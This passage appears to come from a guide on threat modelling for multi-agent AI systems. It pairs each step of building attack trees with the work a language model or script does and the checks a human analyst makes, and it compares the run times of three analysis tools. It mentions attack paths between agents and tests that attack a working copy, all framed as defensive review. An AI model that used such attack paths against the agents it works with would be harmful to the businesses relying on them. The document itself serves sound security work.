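| Choose the top threats | A language model suggests candidates | Decides with the people responsible for the business |
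| Draw the component trees | A language model writes a first draft | Corrects the gates and breaks down vague leaves |
| Join the trees | Code analysis suggests which agents to compare | Compares sender, channel, authority and content |
| Remove branches | Scripts make the forbidden calls | Confirms that no agent can change the permission |
| Check the worst paths | Tests attack a working copy | Defines the harm and reviews the results |

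A formal model is probably worth writing only for a small part of the system, such as the route from the supplier register to the payment tool. That part changes less often than the agents' prompts, and a mistake there would be expensive.

The tools also suit different schedules. AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds per program, so a company could run it after every code change and compare the new graph with the previous one. If a new edge appeared between two agents, the analyst would check that join again. AgentLens takes longer and its findings need expert review, so it is better run before a release. ThreatForest needs about nine minutes of computing time, but someone then has to read around 240 attack steps. It is most useful when a team has no threat model yet, or after a redesign large enough that the old trees no longer fit.
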